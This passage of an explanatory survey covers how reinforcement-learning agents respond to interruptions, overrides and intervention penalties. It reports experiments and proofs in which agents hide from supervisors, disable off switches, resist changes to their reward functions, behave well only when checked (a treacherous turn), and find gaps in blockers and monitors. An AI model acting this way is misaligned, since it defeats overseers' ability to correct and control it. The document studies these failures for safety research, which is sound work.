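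The TI-ignoring agent's good result depends partly on the layout. The agent starts with a wall on its right and the user directly below, so the short route to the rocks crosses the user's square. The agent neither resists nor seeks correction, so if the user had stood in a far corner, it would have had no reason to go there and would have kept gathering rocks.

### What the two claims assume

Everitt and colleagues derive these results from causal influence diagrams. For the TI-considering agent, a path runs from its present action through the later settings to its later actions, and from there to the states it scores now. The agent can therefore gain by influencing the settings. For the TI-ignoring agent, the path stops at the later settings, because the later actions in its plan do not depend on them.

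Both results require the implemented reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions and not, for example, through people's trust in it. The function must also score only the state of the world. If it rewarded the agent for each step on which the function remained in force, even a TI-ignoring agent would have a reason to protect it.

The result for TI-considering agents also requires the assumption that changes to the reward function reveal nothing about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter a setting to see how the user reacts. A TI-ignoring agent cannot plan to use such information, because it assumes that its later choices will not depend on the later settings.

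Under these assumptions, a TI-considering agent's only reason to influence its reward function is to preserve it. It would still have no reason to object to a change that left its best policy the same, such as a user doubling both d and r. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its reward function at all, even though the process that sets it may still be riggable. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that many real settings will satisfy the assumptions only in part.

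A TI-considering agent is also harder to build. It has to work backwards from the last step and calculate what it would do under every reward function it might have by then. A TI-ignoring agent compares policies by its present reward function, without predicting any corrections. Designers can build one by accident. Everitt and colleagues warn that a program is TI-ignoring, and not a direct learner, if it forms a best guess about the intended reward function and then plans as if that guess were final. The robot arm of Losey and colleagues plans this way, because it doesn't account for further pushes.

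### Overrides and safe interruptibility

An override replaces the agent's action without changing its reward function, but the agent may learn to avoid the places where overrides happen. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside. Carrying boxes in earns a bigger reward because it is more important. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. A learner that treats these shutdowns as part of the task has more reason to stay indoors, although nobody meant to discourage it from going out.

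Their remedy starts by treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy instead of an event in the world. During an interruption, the agent follows a fixed policy π_INT, such as standing still or stepping back from a cliff. In state s, the executed policy is

θ · I(s) · π_INT + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π

Here π is the agent's own policy. I(s), a number from 0 to 1, determines whether the agent should switch to π_INT in state s, and θ limits the probability that it does. Both are part of the agent, and together they give the probability that it switches once someone has pressed the stop button, not how often people press it. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if, for any I and any π_INT, some schedule raises θ towards 1 while the agent's own policy becomes as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions. The agent should end up acting as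 if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

### Why Q-learning ignores interruptions and Sarsa does not

Q-learning and a close relative called Sarsa both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for each action a in each state s, of the total reward that will follow. Suppose the learner takes action a in state s, receives reward x and arrives in state s′. It then moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards a target:

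Q-learning: x + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: x + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action taken next

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning updates its estimates as if the best available action will come next, even if a different one does. Sarsa uses the action actually taken next, which the supervisor chooses during an interruption.

An online-learning version of the delivery robot shows the difference. Suppose its implemented reward function always gives 10 for taking the short corridor, although the residents mind it doing so. When the supervisor sees the robot there, she overrides "go on" with "turn back" nine times in ten, and turning back is worth 3. Without discounting, Q-learning values entering the corridor in view at max(10, 3) = 10, the same as entering unseen. Sarsa values it at 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so the Sarsa robot learns to enter unseen, which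 is worth 10. If every route were in view, it would learn to take the long corridor, which is worth 4 and is what the residents want. The Q-learning robot has no reason to hide, but it will try the short corridor every day, however often she turns it back.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Sarsa is not safely interruptible with an example that has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. The agent can stay where it is and earn a reward of 0.9 per step, for a discounted total of 1.8. It can instead earn 1 per step, for a total of 2, by also visiting the other state. But interruptions there force it to take an action that earns nothing, and if at least half of them take effect, the second plan is worth no more than 1.75. Sarsa then learns to stay where it is and is never interrupted again.

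A small change repairs Sarsa. In the version that Orseau and Armstrong call Safe Sarsa, the learner samples a new a′ from its own policy instead of using the action it carried out. The supervisor still controls what the robot does, but her choice no longer enters the target.

### How often interruptions may take effect

The proofs assume a finite world in which the agent can get from any state to any other. They also require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, while its random exploration fades and its policy settles on the actions with the highest estimated values. Interruptions can violate this requirement. The delivery robot can learn that going on is worth 10 only because the supervisor lets it through one time in ten. If she always stopped it, it might never learn this.

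Some calls for an interruption must therefore fail. In one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, on the agent's n-th visit to a state,

chance of a random action = c / √n

θ = 1 − c′ / √n

where c and c′ are constants of at most 1. The chance that the agent explores and escapes interruption is then at least c · c′ / n. Because the sum of 1/n grows without limit, every action keeps recurring.

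If both constants are 1, the agent has a one in ten chance of ignoring a call on its hundredth visit to a state, and a one in a hundred chance on its ten-thousandth. A designer could accept this in a simulator, but hardly in a robot that works among people. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster.

They also prove a weaker result for an ideal agent that no computer could run. This agent learns to act well in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, and its shortfall compared with the best uninterrupted policy, averaged over time, shrinks to zero. They offer this as a counter-example to the argument that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward.

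### What the definition leaves out

Everitt and colleagues object that Orseau and Armstrong do not spell out how safe interruptibility affects an agent's incentives. Orseau and Armstrong's definition compares the policy the agent finally learns with the best policy for a world without interruptions. An agent could satisfy the definition after avoiding its supervisor for its first million steps. It could also satisfy it while driving out of the supervisor's sight every day, if that route happened to be the shortest.

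Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designer has chosen a correct reward function. This is reasonable in the warehouse, because the robot did nothing wrong by going out in the rain. But the delivery robot has the wrong reward function, and a learner that ignores overrides discards the only evidence of that error.

How an interruption reaches the learner also matters. In an informal experiment, Möhn trained Q-learning and a variant of Sarsa to balance a pole on a moving cart, and interrupted them whenever the cart went more than one unit to the right. Both kept further to the left than they did without interruptions. The cart's average position shifted from −0.06 to −0.12 under Sarsa and from −0.07 to −0.16 under Q-learning. These averages exclude the time that uninterrupted carts spent after crossing the one-unit line. The result is consistent with the theorem, because each interruption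 ended the episode and so cut off all further reward, instead of substituting another action. Möhn also did not raise the rate of interruptions gradually, and drew no firm conclusion from the results.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that when several agents learn together, each also learns how the others behave, so interrupting one can affect what another learns. Suppose a supervisor often stops one robot in a corridor, and a second robot learns to expect an obstacle there. The second robot has then learned the pattern of interruptions, even though nobody interrupted it and its own algorithm is safely interruptible. The paper concludes that giving every agent a safely interruptible algorithm is not enough. It also considers the original definition of safe interruptibility ill-suited to this setting, because that definition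 relies on each agent learning an optimal policy, and proposes a replacement called dynamic safe interruptibility.

### A general model of modified actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, put the question of incentives at the centre. They add one element to the usual model of states, actions and rewards, a function

P_A(a | π, s)

that gives the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its own policy is π. They call the result a *modified-action Markov decision process*. The agent's own policy is its virtual policy, and what it actually does is its empirical policy. The model covers overrides, but also damaged motors and safety filters. Since P_A depends on the whole of π, it can even describe a supervisor who examines how the agent would behave elsewhere before letting it act.

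An agent may respond to such modifications in two ways. It has an *adversarial state incentive* if it gains by creating situations where modifications restrict it less, for instance by disabling an off switch or hiding. It has an *adversarial policy incentive* if it gains by choosing actions, or shaping its policy, to avoid triggering the modification, for instance by adopting a policy that only looks harmless on inspection. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a trained filter on its actions.

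A learner's objective determines which of these incentives it has. Langlois and Everitt compare four objectives, which all lead to optimal policies in an ordinary environment but lead to different policies once something modifies the agent's actions.

| Objective | Example | What the learner assumes about its next action | Adversarial state incentive | Adversarial policy incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
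| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | Nothing; it compares whole policies by total reward | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | It will take the best action, unmodified | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | It will follow its own policy, unmodified | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | It will do what it actually does, modifications included | Yes | No |

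Virtual Sarsa, like Safe Sarsa, draws the next action from the agent's own policy. Empirical Sarsa, the ordinary form of Sarsa, allows for modifications at later steps but not at the present one, because it picks its present action as though it would certainly carry that action out.

Langlois and Everitt prove that the estimates of Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to those of an environment without modifications, provided that the learner keeps encountering every action in every state. Virtual Sarsa's own choices must also converge to the actions with the highest estimates. This extends Orseau and Armstrong's result to modifications that depend on the policy in any way.

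Empirical Sarsa may have no policy to converge to. In one example, no policy remains the best choice once the agent follows it. The agent can stop with a reward of 2, stop with a loss of 2, or take a reward of 1 and choose again. If it picks the third option with certainty, a supervisor forces it to take the second instead. Taking 1 and choosing again looks best while the agent is undecided, but once the agent commits to that plan, the plan is worth only −0.8 and stopping with 2 looks better.

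### An agent that behaves well in simulation

Langlois and Everitt built a small environment to show how these agents differ. At the start, the agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real, and one time in ten it gets the opposite of what it chose. It can then complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Honest completion earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while the exploit earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Aborting earns −3. Whenever the agent enters the real task, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort.

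Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The expected rewards below follow from the payoffs and the one-in-ten chance of a swap.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, has to abort | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, has to abort | −2.6 |
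| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, has to abort | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Completes honestly | Completes honestly | 1.8 |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa keep trying the exploit and getting caught. They behave honestly at first, only because of the order in which they break ties, and then learn a policy that earns far less. Empirical Sarsa predicts that it would have to abort in reality, so it keeps to the simulation, where no one intervenes. But it does not learn that behaving honestly in simulation would get it past the supervisor.

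Evolution strategies did find the policy with the highest reward, which is to behave well in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality, but they needed far more training data than the other methods. This method makes small random changes to a whole policy and favours those that raise the total reward. It has no representation of a supervisor or of an intention to deceive one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such behaviour a "treacherous turn". Langlois and Everitt conclude that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable despite their low reward, because they make the fault in the reward function obvious to the person watching.

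### Leaving the off switch alone and drinking the whisky

A second pair of experiments used worlds from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments. In the off-switch world, a robot has to pass through a narrow corridor where an interruption may freeze it for the rest of the episode. It can first press a button that disables the switch. This world has little in common with the off-switch game, in which a robot reasons about what a person wants. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses the same world, gives the chance of freezing as 50 per cent. Without an interruption, the direct route takes 8 steps and scores 42, while the detour to the button takes 12 steps and scores 38. Even if a frozen episode scored zero rather than a negative total, the direct route would average only 21, so a robot that includes interrupted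 episodes in its average should press the button.

In the whisky world, a bottle of whisky stands on the robot's path to its goal in a grid. Drinking the whisky earns a small reward but makes most of the robot's later moves random. To make learning easier, Langlois and Everitt shrank the grid and biased the random moves away from the goal.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
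|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No algorithm gets both worlds right. Each one either accounts for modifications to its actions and avoids both drunkenness and interruption, or ignores them both. The result for Virtual Sarsa in the off-switch world is less certain than the others, because individual runs fluctuated between the two strategies during training. Langlois and Everitt attribute the fluctuation to the fixed learning rate they used there.

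*AI Safety Gridworlds* had reported the same behaviour for Q-learning and ordinary Sarsa. According to Langlois and Everitt, it attributed the difference between the two algorithms to whether they learn off-policy or on-policy. An off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning, can learn about the best policy while following another, whereas an on-policy algorithm learns about the policy it follows. But Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and behaves like Q-learning, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are also on-policy and differ from each other in the simulation experiment. Knowing that an algorithm is on-policy is therefore not enough to predict whether it will leave the switch alone. That depends on which next action its update uses, or whether it learns only from total reward.

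A designer can get the right behaviour in both worlds by recording drunken moves and interruptions differently. Suppose a drunken robot tries to go right but goes left. If the learner records the action as "left", it learns that going left leads to the left, and nothing about whisky. If it records "right", it learns that its moves often fail after whisky, and Q-learning will then avoid the bottle. When an interruption freezes the robot, the learner should instead record that the robot chose to stand still. If it records a failed attempt to move, it learns that moves can fail in the corridor, which gives Q-learning too a reason to press the button.

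This requires the designer to know in advance which modifications are supervision and which are damage. It also works only if the modification depends on what the policy would do in the current state, so it does not work when the supervisor examines the agent's behaviour in other states, as in the simulation experiment.

### The price of ignoring correction

An agent that ignores coming corrections cannot prepare for them. The TI-ignoring agent may spend a morning filling the goal area with rocks, even when all the evidence suggests that the user will ask for diamonds at noon. This wastes time in a gridworld, and if the work were irreversible, the correction would come too late to help. Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that people switch off every night at two o'clock. They want the robot to finish or secure its work beforehand without resisting the shutdown, and they suspect that this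 needs a quite different solution. A learner that treats corrections as evidence about a fixed goal does better, because it can plan for several reward functions at once and may take more care about side effects.

If a fault is about to change the agent's reward function, a TI-considering agent will try to prevent it, while a TI-ignoring agent will let it happen. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between them depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. A user who can notice and undo a fault in time has good reason to prefer the TI-ignoring agent, but its willingness to accept corrections is of no use if the fault also stops the user from making them.

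Indifference also protects the off switch only weakly. In the off-switch world, the only reason Q-learning doesn't press the button is that the detour takes four extra steps. If the button were on the shortest route, a Q-learner would press it on the way and disable its own off switch, even though it gains nothing from being harder to stop.

Ignoring overrides has an advantage when supervision will end. Langlois and Everitt give the example of a car whose supervisor keeps it from driving off the road during training but not afterwards. A learner that relies on the supervisor's corrections may never learn to steer away from the edge. A learner that plans as though it will carry out its own actions has to learn this, if its reward function penalises leaving the road. If the reward function is wrong, as it is for the delivery robot, the same learner will take the harmful action as soon as supervision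 ends.

An agent may also perform badly after it regains control. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) uses the modified-action model to study a simulated drone that steers through traffic. The drone's neural network has a memory because the drone often cannot see the other aircraft. During an override, this memory keeps updating from manoeuvres the network did not choose. Conrad and colleagues found that this left less usable information about the task in the memory and raised the risk of a collision after the override ended. Their best design, which gives the network information about the interruption, reduced these collisions by 74 per cent compared with the standard network and performed no worse without interruptions. An agent can therefore have information about an override without having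 a reason to prevent one, although the study did not test for such a reason.

### Beyond small tables

The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa concern learners that store a separate estimate for every action in every state. A deep learner shares its network's parameters across states, so what it learns from an override in one corridor can alter its estimates for another. It also never visits every state. The proofs therefore do not apply to deep learners, even those that use Q-learning's update rule.

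*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) comes closest to testing the reward-function half of the problem with deep networks. When its agent receives a reward that the agent's model did not predict, the agent trains two temporary copies of itself, one that learns from the new experience and one that does not. It scores the behaviour of both copies by its current estimates and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In one test, a version of rocks and diamonds, a switch raises the observed reward for rocks from −1 to 10. An ordinary deep Q-learner exploited the switch, but the agent that screened its experience did about as well as one trained on the true reward.

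This agent needs a starting set of experience without any exploits, which in the gridworlds came from versions with the loophole removed. Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the agent's scores are always within ε of the true values, it will reject any experience that would lower its true performance by more than 2ε. But when a user corrects a wrong reward function, the user is disputing the agent's current values. The rule does not distinguish a reward that changed because the agent pressed a switch from one that changed because the user stepped in. Like a TI-considering agent, the agent would presumably reject both, though the experiments did not include a user who makes corrections.

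No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to directly test whether Q-learning and Sarsa still respond differently to overrides when they use deep networks. Researchers have tested language models in the off-switch world, where *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) counts an agent as safe if it neither disables nor avoids the switch. But a language model could fail that test by working out from the description that pressing the button increases its reward, without learning this from being overridden.

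Policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models, are a larger gap. They raise the probability of actions that preceded high reward. If an override lowers the reward later in an episode, the earlier actions that led to the override should become less likely, so one would expect such a learner to drift away from supervision. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a policy can be made safely interruptible.

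Langlois and Everitt tested one policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, in a single artificial task. The agent chooses among three levers with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, but the environment favours whichever levers the agent's policy makes least likely. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa always chose the best lever and averaged −0.46. Evolution strategies learned to choose mostly the worst lever and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices between the best and middle levers and averaged −0.54, less than it would have averaged by choosing at random. It neither ignored the modification nor exploited it, and Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of this behaviour to future work.

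## Interventions scored as penalties

A Q-learning robot ignores overrides only as long as they don't change its reward. In the earlier example, it valued entering the short corridor at 10 whether or not its supervisor was watching. When she is watching, she stops it nine times in ten. If each stop subtracts 1 from the reward for the step before it, entering in view is worth 10 − 0.9 = 9.1, while entering unseen is still worth 10, so the robot learns to hide. A much smaller penalty would have the same effect, because the two options are otherwise worth the same.

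### A reward of −1 for every stop

In the simplest version of the method, interventions are the only source of reward. The designer records −1 for the agent's last action before each intervention and 0 for every other action, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest total. Nobody has to write a reward function, and the supervisor doesn't need to know how to do the task well, as long as she can tell when the agent is doing it badly.

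The table compares this score for the delivery robot with the intended reward from the earlier example, where a stop reduces the reward by 1 and the robot then takes the long corridor.

| Route | Penalty score at p = 0.5 | Intended reward, residents do not mind | Intended reward, residents mind | Intended reward at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long corridor | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Short corridor, unseen | 0 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
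| Short corridor, in view | −0.5 | 9.3 | 1.7 | 5.5 |

The long corridor and the unseen short corridor both score 0, although using the long one never disturbs anybody and using the short one unseen disturbs the residents half the time. The penalty therefore does not distinguish good conduct from staying out of sight. The route with the highest intended reward also gets the lowest score. Even if the residents certainly do not mind, the robot loses 0.1 on average by using the short corridor in view and nothing by avoiding it.

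Adding a reward for the task helps only if that reward covers what the supervisor cares about. Suppose the robot earns 10 for reaching its destination by any route and loses 1 for each stop. The long corridor and the unseen short corridor now tie at 10. If the designer also rewards speed, the unseen short corridor scores higher, even if the residents object to the robot using it.

Adding a large penalty to a correct reward function can make a robot avoid being seen. A robot that is 80 per cent confident of the residents' approval values the short corridor at 7.78 in view and 6 unseen, and it expects 0.26 stops in view. If the designer adds a further penalty of more than about 6.85 per stop, the robot takes the short corridor unseen. A robot that is 50 per cent confident would take the long corridor under any further penalty above 3 per stop. The same penalty can therefore make a robot more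 careful or more secretive, depending on how confident it already is of the residents' approval.

### Blocks, penalties and a gap in the filter

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) combined penalties with overrides. A person watched an agent learn to play Atari video games. Whenever the agent chose an action that would cause a "catastrophe", the person substituted a safe action and replaced the reward for that step with a penalty. After four and a half hours, a neural network trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking. The researchers had to define the catastrophes themselves because nothing in these games really matters. In Pong, for example, the agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen.

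Saunders and colleagues prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders by blocking catastrophic actions and penalizing the agent for attempting them. Agents that received the penalty without the block never stopped causing catastrophes, even in Pong, where the penalty exceeded anything an agent could earn in a whole game. The researchers attribute this to forgetting, in which a network that no longer experiences a mistake gradually overwrites what it learned from it. An agent that had mastered Pong still attempted a catastrophic action about once in 80 games, and it stopped only when the researchers froze its learning and removed the randomness from its choices. This kind of penalty needs to be renewed, so a designer cannot assume that an agent will keep avoiding the action after the supervisor has left.

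In Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote, and the catastrophe was defined as losing a life on the first level. Agents often learn to die there on purpose, because dying at the right moment lets them repeat the level, where points come more easily than on the second. The blocking network stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The network presumably failed to detect the danger because it had been trained on few similar images.

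An agent without a blocker can use the ordinary trick, so the detour to the corner was probably worthwhile only because of the blocker. By the earlier test, that would make it a way of avoiding correction. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels and retrained the network, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for agents with no oversight.

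The blocking network also becomes harder to train once the agent has learned to avoid catastrophes, because there are fewer examples to learn from. Early in Pong, about one observation in 166 showed a catastrophe, and collecting the 120 examples the network needed took about four hours. With the trained agent, the proportion fell to about one in 100,000. Saunders and colleagues calculate that a person would need 110 days to collect as many examples from such an agent.

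Developers also use automated monitors to penalise unwanted behaviour in language models. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that models can learn to evade even highly accurate monitors. They also found that monitors which give the model a stronger learning signal suppress the unwanted behaviour more, but models also evade them more often.

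### Learning from the decision to step in

Saunders and colleagues kept the game's own score, but *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) showed that an agent can learn from the penalty alone. The method starts from the observation that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. For example, a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision shows the car very little about good driving. A car that imitates the driver learns to brake late, whereas a car that tries to avoid interventions may learn to stay out of such situations. Lin and colleagues (2026) cite the method as an example of using interventions for more than imitation.

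Luo and colleagues tested it on simulated bodies and on a real robot arm. In the simulations, a program played the supervisor. It compared the agent's action with the one it would have taken itself, using an estimate Q of the total reward to follow:

P(intervention) = β if Q(supervisor's action) > Q(agent's action) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

The threshold δ sets how much worse the agent's action must be before the supervisor objects, and β is the reliability of her decision, typically 0.95. This β is a plain probability, unlike the coefficient in the Boltzmann formula. The supervisor could act poorly herself even when her judgement was good.

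In one task, a two-legged figure had to walk, and a score of 100 matched expert performance. An agent that treated interventions as penalties learned to score 103 with a supervisor who could reach only about 20 herself. A standard method that imitates the supervisor's corrections reached 12. When interventions came at random instead, the penalty-based agent scored 19, so most of its success with this supervisor depended on when she stepped in. Poor judgement by the supervisor also lowered the score, which fell from 103 to 34 when she based her decisions on value estimates from a very weak player's data.

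Random interventions did little harm when the supervisor was an expert. The agent scored 107 with them, compared with 109 with well-judged interventions. An agent can't learn how good an action was from being stopped at random, so it presumably learned from the supervisor's actions, which the method also stores as training data.

On the real arm, a human operator took control with a 3D mouse whenever the arm seemed to be doing badly. After about 20 minutes of training, the arm could insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and it succeeded in all 20 trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with a success rate of 95 per cent. These experiments show that the method can work under close supervision, where the arm has little opportunity to hide poor performance. The operator beside it could see everything it did, and would presumably have taken over if it had held still.

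### The assumption that someone is always watching

Luo and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one:

shortfall ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δ · ε / (1 − γ)

V* is the value of the best policy, and V_exp is the value of the supervisor's own policy. V_ref is the value of the reference policy, which she uses to judge the agent and which may be better than her own. ε measures how often the learned policy departs from the supervisor's policy and the reference policy, and γ is the discount factor. If the supervisor tolerates only small errors, the learned policy is nearly as good as the better of those two policies.

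The proof assumes that the formula for interventions holds in every state, with the same β, which must exceed one half. This means that the supervisor can observe the agent in every state, and that a bad action always brings more interventions than a good one.

We can apply this assumption to the corridors. Suppose the supervisor watches both, knows whether the residents mind, and steps in with probability 0.9 against the worse choice and 0.1 against the better one. If the residents mind, the robot loses 0.9 on average in the short corridor and 0.1 in the long one. If they do not mind, the long corridor is the worse choice because it wastes 6, so the average losses are reversed. In either building, a robot that learns from experience ends up in the right corridor without being told what the residents want.

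Once the unseen route is open, the robot loses 0 by taking it, because nobody steps in there whatever the robot does. In view, it loses 0.1 even in the right corridor, because even a good supervisor sometimes stops it needlessly. The robot therefore scores better by hiding than by behaving perfectly in view. The supervisor in this example also has to object when the robot wastes time, not only when it disturbs residents. Otherwise, the robot has no reason to leave the long corridor in a building where nobody minds.

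### The geometry of being stopped least

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, make this dependence on the supervisor precise. They describe a policy by how often it leads to each combination of a state s and an action a:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · P(state s and action a at time t)

The numbers d(s, a) add up to 1 and are the coordinates of a point. If the agent may also choose actions at random, the points for all possible policies fill a *polytope*, a flat-sided solid in any number of dimensions.

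Let φ(s, a) be the probability that the supervisor intervenes when the agent takes action a in state s. The policy's overall rate of interventions is

I(d) = Σ d(s, a) · φ(s, a)

The number of interventions is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so it changes at a constant rate in any given direction. It is therefore lowest at a corner of the polytope, along an edge or across a whole side. Pronovost and colleagues call the set of policies with the fewest interventions the *minimal-intervention face*.

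The delivery robot's three routes are the corners of a triangle, and every other point in the triangle is a random mixture of them. Two of the routes have no stops and the third has some, so the mixtures with the fewest stops lie on the edge between the long corridor and the unseen short one. This edge is the minimal-intervention face, and a robot whose only goal is to avoid stops has no preference among the points on it.

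The *informativeness* of interventions is how tightly this face narrows behaviour down to doing the task well. Pronovost and colleagues measure it by the largest difference in true reward r* between two policies on the face:

gap = max Σ (d(s, a) − d′(s, a)) · r*(s, a)

A small gap means the interventions are informative. The gap is zero if the supervisor reacts to every departure from the best policy, because the face then shrinks to a single point. If she reacts to only one bad action in one state, the face may include nearly every policy. The robot's gap is 14 if the residents mind, because the two ends of the edge are then worth 4 and −10, and 6 if they don't, because the ends are then worth 4 and 10. The gap is zero if the supervisor watches both corridors and objects to the worse choice, and there is no unseen route.

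φ is equally low where the supervisor approves and where she is absent. The agent's data doesn't distinguish these cases, so neither more training nor a better learning algorithm would help the agent tell them apart. The designer has to supply the missing information by having the supervisor watch more places or intervene for more reasons, or by adding another signal.

### Pursuing a reward of zero

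Pronovost and colleagues work out which point on the face the agent will choose. The algorithm of Luo and colleagues is one of a family that adds a bonus for *entropy*, meaning unpredictability in the agent's choices, so that the agent keeps exploring. As the weight of this bonus, ω, shrinks towards zero, the agent first minimises interventions and uses the bonus only to choose among policies that tie.

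Suppose some policy never triggers an intervention. The policies on the face are then those that use only permitted actions, which are actions that the supervisor does not react to and that cannot lead to a state where her intervention is unavoidable. All these policies have an intervention rate of zero, so only the entropy bonus distinguishes between them. Pronovost and colleagues prove that the result is the same as giving the agent zero reward for everything and letting it behave as randomly as the permitted actions allow. The agent therefore learns what it must not do but receives no other goal.

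In the corridor example, the robot would take the long corridor half the time and the unseen short one the other half. If the residents mind, its average intended reward is −3, worse than the 1.7 it would have earned by always using the short corridor in view.

A larger entropy bonus does not solve the problem. Pronovost and colleagues show that it can raise the rate of interventions, because the agent then accepts some stops in return for less predictable behaviour.

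They also prove that if the face contains at least two points, no rule for choosing among them is right for every task, because whichever point the rule picks, some reward function makes another point better. But if the gap is at most ε, any rule loses at most ε. A designer who relies on penalties alone therefore depends entirely on how informative the supervisor is.

### A lander that avoids the ground

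The earlier example of a spacecraft that hovers to escape correction closely resembles one of their experiments. In the simulated game Lunar Lander, the agent has to land a spacecraft on a pad. A programmed supervisor stopped the lander whenever it came down too fast near the ground. The agent could avoid stops by landing gently or by staying away from the ground, and the penalty learner stayed away. Its behaviour also varied from run to run, as one would expect of an agent with no reason to prefer one option over another.

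The lander kept to places where the supervisor had no reason to act. She could observe it throughout, but for the learning algorithm, staying in those places was equivalent to hiding from view.

In another set of experiments, the supervisor stepped in when the agent's action was worse than the best available one by more than a set threshold. In Lunar Lander, the researchers used thresholds of 5, 3 and 1 for weakly, moderately and highly informative interventions. The penalty learner did well at a threshold of 1 and worse as the threshold rose. In a second simulated task, where a two-legged "cheetah" should run fast, the penalty learner bounced up and down and moved forward slowly.

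Delay did even more damage, because when the supervisor stopped the lander some steps after its mistake, the penalty applied to whatever the lander was doing by then. The table shows the share of successful landings, with 95 per cent confidence intervals, for the penalty learner and for a repaired version that also stays close to an earlier policy.

| Delay in steps | Penalty alone | Penalty plus earlier policy |
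|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 ± 0.16 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.27 ± 0.25 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| 16 | 0.39 ± 0.20 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| 32 | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| 64 | 0.02 ± 0.03 | 0.99 ± 0.01 |

The intervals for short delays are wide, so the exact order of those results means little. At 32 steps, the penalty learner almost never landed.

The supervisor was a program in every experiment. Pronovost and colleagues preferred this because it let them control how informative the interventions were. They leave tests with people to future work. Their supervisors could only stop the agent, whereas those of Luo and colleagues could also take over and show it what to do. The two sets of results therefore do not conflict, since Luo and colleagues had better-informed stops and additional data, both of which help provide information that a penalty alone does not.

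### Staying close to an earlier policy

The repair begins with a *prior policy*, which the agent might have learned by imitating demonstrations. The agent then minimises interventions while also paying for departures from this policy. It maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ · (−φ(s, a) − ω · D)

where D measures how much the agent's probabilities for its next action differ from those of the prior policy, and ω is now the weight of this difference. As ω shrinks towards zero, the agent again ends up on the minimal-intervention face. But it now chooses among the policies there as though its reward for each action were the logarithm of the probability that the prior policy gives to that action. Permitted actions that the prior policy favours score highly, so the agent keeps doing what it used to do unless that gets it stopped. Pronovost and colleagues prove that it will not suffer more interventions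 than the prior policy did.

The repaired agent landed the spacecraft even when the supervisor watched only for fast descents. When she missed 99 per cent of the moments when she should have stepped in, it still landed 95 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for an agent trained on the penalty alone. A missed stop only makes the average penalty smaller. Needless stops hurt the repaired agent more, because each one cuts an attempt short and the agent learns nothing about what would have followed. When needless stops interrupted about 99 per cent of normal landings, its success rate fell to 61 per cent, about the same as the penalty-only agent's.

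In one test, the supervisor objected even to the speeds at which an expert would descend. The agent found a new way to complete the task: it approached the pad very slowly and circled back if its first attempt failed, which neither the expert nor the prior policy had done.

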